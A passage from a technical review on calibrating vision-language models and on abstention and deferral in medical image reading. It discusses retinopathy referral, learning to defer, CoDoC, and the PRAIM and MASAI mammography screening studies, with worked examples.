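If tuning increases the class's distance from 0.5 to 0.9, $\gamma_c$ is 0.67. With two labels whose similarities differ by 0.02, the score then falls from 0.88 to 0.79. The correction reduced CoOp's average ECE on new classes from 13.84% to 7.00% and left the tuned classes unchanged. It did much less for methods whose ECE was already low, such as KgCoOp, which went from 4.36% to 4.32%.

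Because the correction differs between classes, it can also change how images are ranked by confidence. This could help a model decide when to abstain if the correction lowers the scores of classes with many errors, but Wang and colleagues report only calibration measures.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the same two opposite errors and tries to prevent them during tuning by adding two terms to the loss. One widens the gaps between logits on the tuned classes, and the other keeps the text representations close to their arrangement in the original CLIP.

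Tuning a model can lower its log loss without improving its calibration. In *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026), adapting a model that chooses among supplied labels reduced its log loss on photographs of textures from 2.70 to 1.93, but its ECE rose slightly, from 19.1% to 20.4%. Log loss depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and accuracy had improved.

### Confidence stated in words

Multimodal chat models, which accept images and answer in text, offer two kinds of confidence score. One is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, which works much like a softmax score. The other is a percentage that the model states when asked. Stated percentages have been tested mostly on questions about images, which often require reading or reasoning, so the results are only a rough guide to how these models would do at classifying images.

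*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly looked at one kind of score or a narrow range of tests, and proposes a method that extracts both kinds of score and calibrates them together. However, good calibration would not be enough for abstaining. A model that stated 90% confidence for every answer and was right 90% of the time would be well calibrated, but its scores, like those of the invented classifier Flat, would be useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

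Stated percentages can also be badly calibrated. *VMMU* (2025) tested models on Vietnamese questions that combine text and images, then asked for their confidence in a second message. GPT-4.1's stated confidence averaged 96.8%, with an ECE of 48.2%, so it was right on only about half the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 93.2%, with an ECE of 33.8%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 56.7%, with an ECE of 17.7%. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) likewise found better calibration in models that reason with images.

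The *VMMU* figures suggest that o3 was underconfident. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Gemini must have been right on at least 59.4% of the questions. o3 had the highest accuracy of the models tested, so it must also have been right at least that often, but its average confidence was below 59.4%. These models date from 2025, and the results do not show whether newer ones make the same errors.

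## Abstention in medical image reading, 2017 to 2026

When a classifier in a clinic abstains, a person usually has to read the image instead. The classifier's error rate on the images it answers therefore measures only part of the outcome, which also depends on how well that person reads the remaining images and how much the extra reading burdens the clinic and the patient.

### Referring uncertain photographs of the retina

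Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye to find it early. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a network could pick out the photographs it should leave to a doctor. It used Monte Carlo dropout and measured uncertainty by the spread of the predicted disease probabilities over repeated passes.

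The network classified about 87% of 53,576 test photographs correctly. After it referred the 20% it was least certain about, it classified at least 90% of the rest correctly. Per 100 photographs, it made about 13 errors in all and at most 8 on the 80 it kept. At least 5 of the 20 referred photographs had therefore been misclassified, and up to 15 had been classified correctly.

The referrals made some medical sense. A doctor would want to further examine patients with one healthy eye and one diseased eye. At one threshold, photographs from such patients made up nearly 20% of the referred group and about 8% of the rest, although the network processed each eye separately.

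Leibig and colleagues also report that, for detecting mild disease, referring photographs by the plain softmax score did worse than referring them at random when up to about 30% of cases were referred. They conclude that the score is miscalibrated and that referral needs a Bayesian method. But they measured performance by the area under the curve for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones, which can improve while the error rate on the remaining photographs gets worse, or the reverse.

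Suppose four diseased eyes have disease probabilities of 0.90, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and six healthy eyes all have 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network classifies seven of the ten correctly. Referring the two eyes at 0.45, which are closest to the cut-off, raises accuracy from 70% to 87.5%. But the share of diseased-healthy pairs in which the diseased eye has the higher probability falls from 75% to 50%. Random referral would leave that share unchanged on average. The softmax result may therefore be due more to the measure than to which photographs the score would refer.

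Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, reported both calibration and abstention results. They trained nine kinds of network to classify cells from cervical smears, ranked them by an equal-weight average of eight measures, including ECE and AURC, and combined the top two. The pair had a 43% lower AURC than the best single network, and its ECE on the worst-calibrated class was 36% lower. None of the gains on individual measures was statistically significant, all the images came from one dataset, and the images used to fit the temperatures were not fully independent of the test set.

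### Whether the doctor would do better

Leibig and colleagues did not measure how well doctors read the referred photographs. A referral helps only if the doctor is more likely than the network to be right on that photograph. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put both kinds of error into one quantity to minimise:

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbf{1}[h(X)\neq Y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(X)=0] + \mathbf{1}[M\neq Y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(X)=1]\,\bigr]$$

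Here $h(X)$ is the classifier's answer, $M$ is the expert's answer and $Y$ is the truth. The rule $r$ equals 1 when the system defers to the expert. The best classifier is the usual one, which picks the most probable class, and the best rule defers when

$$\max_k \mathbb{P}(Y=k \mid X=x) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(M=Y \mid X=x)$$

Chow's rule is the special case in which the loss from deferring is the same for every image. If the expert is wrong more often on some images than on others, no single confidence threshold is right for every image.

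In a hypothetical example that shows the harm, a perfectly calibrated classifier reads two kinds of image and defers whenever its score is below 0.8.

| Kind of image, 100 of each | Classifier right | Doctor right | Errors with the 0.8 threshold | Errors with the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very faint signs | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Unusual anatomy | 90 | 98 | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 160 | 158 | 50 | 32 |

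The threshold sends the faint images to a doctor who reads them worse than the classifier, which adds ten errors. It leaves the images with unusual anatomy to the classifier, although the doctor would have made eight fewer errors on them. The total is 50 errors, compared with 40 for the classifier alone and 42 for the doctor alone. If reading an image also has a cost, deferral is worthwhile only when the doctor's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by at least that cost, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. Deferring the images with unusual anatomy would then be worthwhile only if a reading cost less than 8% as much as an error.

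To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add one output for "defer" to the network's $K$ class outputs and minimise

$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

where $m$ is the expert's answer on that training image. When the expert is wrong, only the ordinary log loss remains. When the expert is right, the network also gains by raising the "defer" output. If the expert is right with probability $q$, a perfectly trained network gives class $k$ the output $\mathbb{P}(Y=k \mid x)/(1+q)$ and gives "defer" the output $q/(1+q)$. For the faint images with two classes, the outputs are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the network answers. For the unusual ones, "defer" has 0.49 and the top class 0.45, so it defers. These outputs are useful for the decision but would mislead anyone who read them as confidence, since the answer with 0.44 is right 70% of the time.

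A simpler method trains one model to estimate the classifier's chance of being right and another to estimate the expert's, then uses the answer of whichever has the higher estimate. Mozannar and Sontag agree that this rule is best if both estimates are perfect, but they object that the classifier does not learn to focus on the images the expert gets wrong. A small network that cannot fit every kind of image would do better if it did. Both methods need the expert's answers on a set of images with known truth, which many clinics do not have.

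Radiologists and networks have different strengths. In a study of liver scans, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the network was better at diagnosing early scarring. A system that divided the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. Using the classifier's own uncertainty can also reduce the number of cases deferred. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added this uncertainty to a learned deferral rule for diagnosing fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. The new rule deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (0.96), a measure that combines precision and recall.

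### CoDoC

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they are not allowed to alter, so they cannot retrain it to work with their doctors. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, leaves the software unchanged and only learns when to use its answer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

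CoDoC needs three things for each past case: the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain that the score runs from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is). Because it measures suspicion of disease, a score near 0 is a confident negative, and the doubtful cases have scores between the two extremes.

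The system then works as follows:

1. Choose how much weight to give sensitivity, the share of diseased cases found, and how much to give specificity, the share of healthy cases cleared.
2. For every possible score, estimate from the past cases whether the clinician or the software does better on that weighted measure.
3. Smooth the estimates over neighbouring scores, because a set of past cases may contain few cancers.
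4. Defer to the clinician in the range of scores where the clinician does better, and use the software's answer elsewhere.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested this on historical mammograms and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, with CoDoC set to improve specificity.

| Cases | Clinicians | Software alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
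| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, first set | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
| US mammograms, second set | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, software from manufacturer 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |

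In double reading, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC matched the sensitivity of double reading with fewer false alarms and reduced human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract reports a 25% drop in false alarms, but the rise in specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% implies a drop of about a fifth. The test half of the second US set had only about 30 cancers, so the 10-point difference in sensitivity between clinicians and software in that set comes from three women.

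In the tuberculosis test, CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial products. For the other two, specificity rose by almost 3 points but sensitivity fell by about 1 point, which Dvijotham and colleagues do not count as an improvement. To check whether a better rule existed, they let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases. Even with that unfair advantage, it hardly improved on these two products. A rule based only on the score must treat all cases with the same score alike, and at almost every score the software was at least as good as the radiologists. A rule that also used the image might still identify cases worth deferring to the radiologists.

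Abstention can help some groups less than others, as Jones and colleagues found, and the UK data may include an example. For women over 70, the software alone had much lower specificity than the human reader. Without knowing the women's ages, CoDoC deferred more of their cases, which recovered much of the lost specificity but not all.

All these results come from simulations with old readings. The simulations assume that a doctor who received only the deferred cases would read them as well as when they were mixed with many easy ones. Dvijotham and Cemgil stated that nobody had tested the system in a working clinic.

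### Photographs refused in Thai clinics

Google deployed its software for detecting diabetic retinopathy in clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. Before the clinics began using the software, a nurse took and assessed the photographs, and an eye specialist reviewed them later. Most nurses said they felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present.

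The software rejected about a fifth of the photographs as ungradable. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and poor light spoils photographs of the retina. Nurses spent time retaking pictures. Patients whose pictures still failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse had seen no sign of disease. This could mean a long journey and a day off work.

These refusals came from a test of whether the photograph was clear enough to grade, not whether the classifier was confident. Such a test can refuse a slightly blurred photograph that the classifier would have graded confidently and correctly, or pass a sharp one that the classifier gets wrong. The Thai figures therefore do not show how a confidence threshold would have performed. They do show how much of a burden any abstention can be when the nearest specialist is far away, and $c$ in Chow's rule would have to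 include that burden.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, screened 7,651 patients at several sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Of these, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for signs of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs, so the total does not show how often the software gave no answer. Retina specialists also checked every photograph as a safeguard.

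### Suspicion and confidence in German breast screening

PRAIM, the largest study of software that labels only some of its cases, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Christian Leibig, who led the 2017 retinopathy study, also worked on PRAIM.

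The software, from the Berlin company Vara, gives each set of mammograms a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and applies two thresholds:

- It tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's list.
- It marked the most suspicious 1.5% for a safety net. A radiologist first read these without help. If the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.
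- It left the remaining 42% or so without a label.

Two radiologists still examined every woman's images, including those with a normal tag, so the software never decided a case alone.

The thresholds apply to suspicion because confidence is a poor guide when disease is rare. The screening found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women, so by that count a program that called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time. If a woman's scan shows a true 2% chance of cancer, the answer "normal" is 98% likely to be right and would pass most confidence thresholds, but her risk is about three times the average and she should still be examined.

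About one in eleven safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. In the group whose radiologists used the software, the safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those led to a diagnosis. Some of the rejected alerts may also have marked cancers, which only later follow-up can reveal. Among all 262,055 examinations tagged normal, radiologists found 45 cancers, a rate of 0.17 per 1,000.

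With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the software and 38.3 without it. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. PRAIM did not test this arrangement, which is the closest the study comes to a classifier that answers some cases and leaves the rest to people.

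The study's main weakness is that radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. They could see the normal tags in their work list before choosing, and some read the tagged examinations with Vara's viewer, then switched to another program for the difficult ones. The comparison group therefore had a larger share of suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched in their mix of readers and share of normal tags.

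| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighting more than doubled the relative gain in detection and changed the recall rate from higher to slightly lower. Several checks support the weighting. In one, the team replaced the software with an imaginary treatment that should have no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%. But weighting cannot adjust for unrecorded reasons, and some of the researchers work for Vara.

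More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never spread. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Some women may therefore have received treatment they did not need.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without software. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which measured suspicion, as in PRAIM. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

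This reduced reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening misses fewer dangerous ones, so the final analysis counted interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

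The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance, though Lund University describes the result as fewer missed cancers. The evidence of a benefit is stronger for sensitivity, which was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it ($p = 0.031$). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

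MASAI is good evidence that a suspicion score can be used to decide how much attention a scan needs. The trial did not test whether software can safely read scans alone, or whether its score estimates the chance that a reading is right.

### When the software or the clinic changes

The effect of a score threshold also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers scored 10 hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%, so under MASAI's rule more than half of them would have had only one reader with either version.

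Moving to a new clinic can also invalidate a guarantee computed on old images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. The software found 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the reader. The team then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care, so they could find problems before any patient's result depended on it. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that the team had to recalibrate the threshold.
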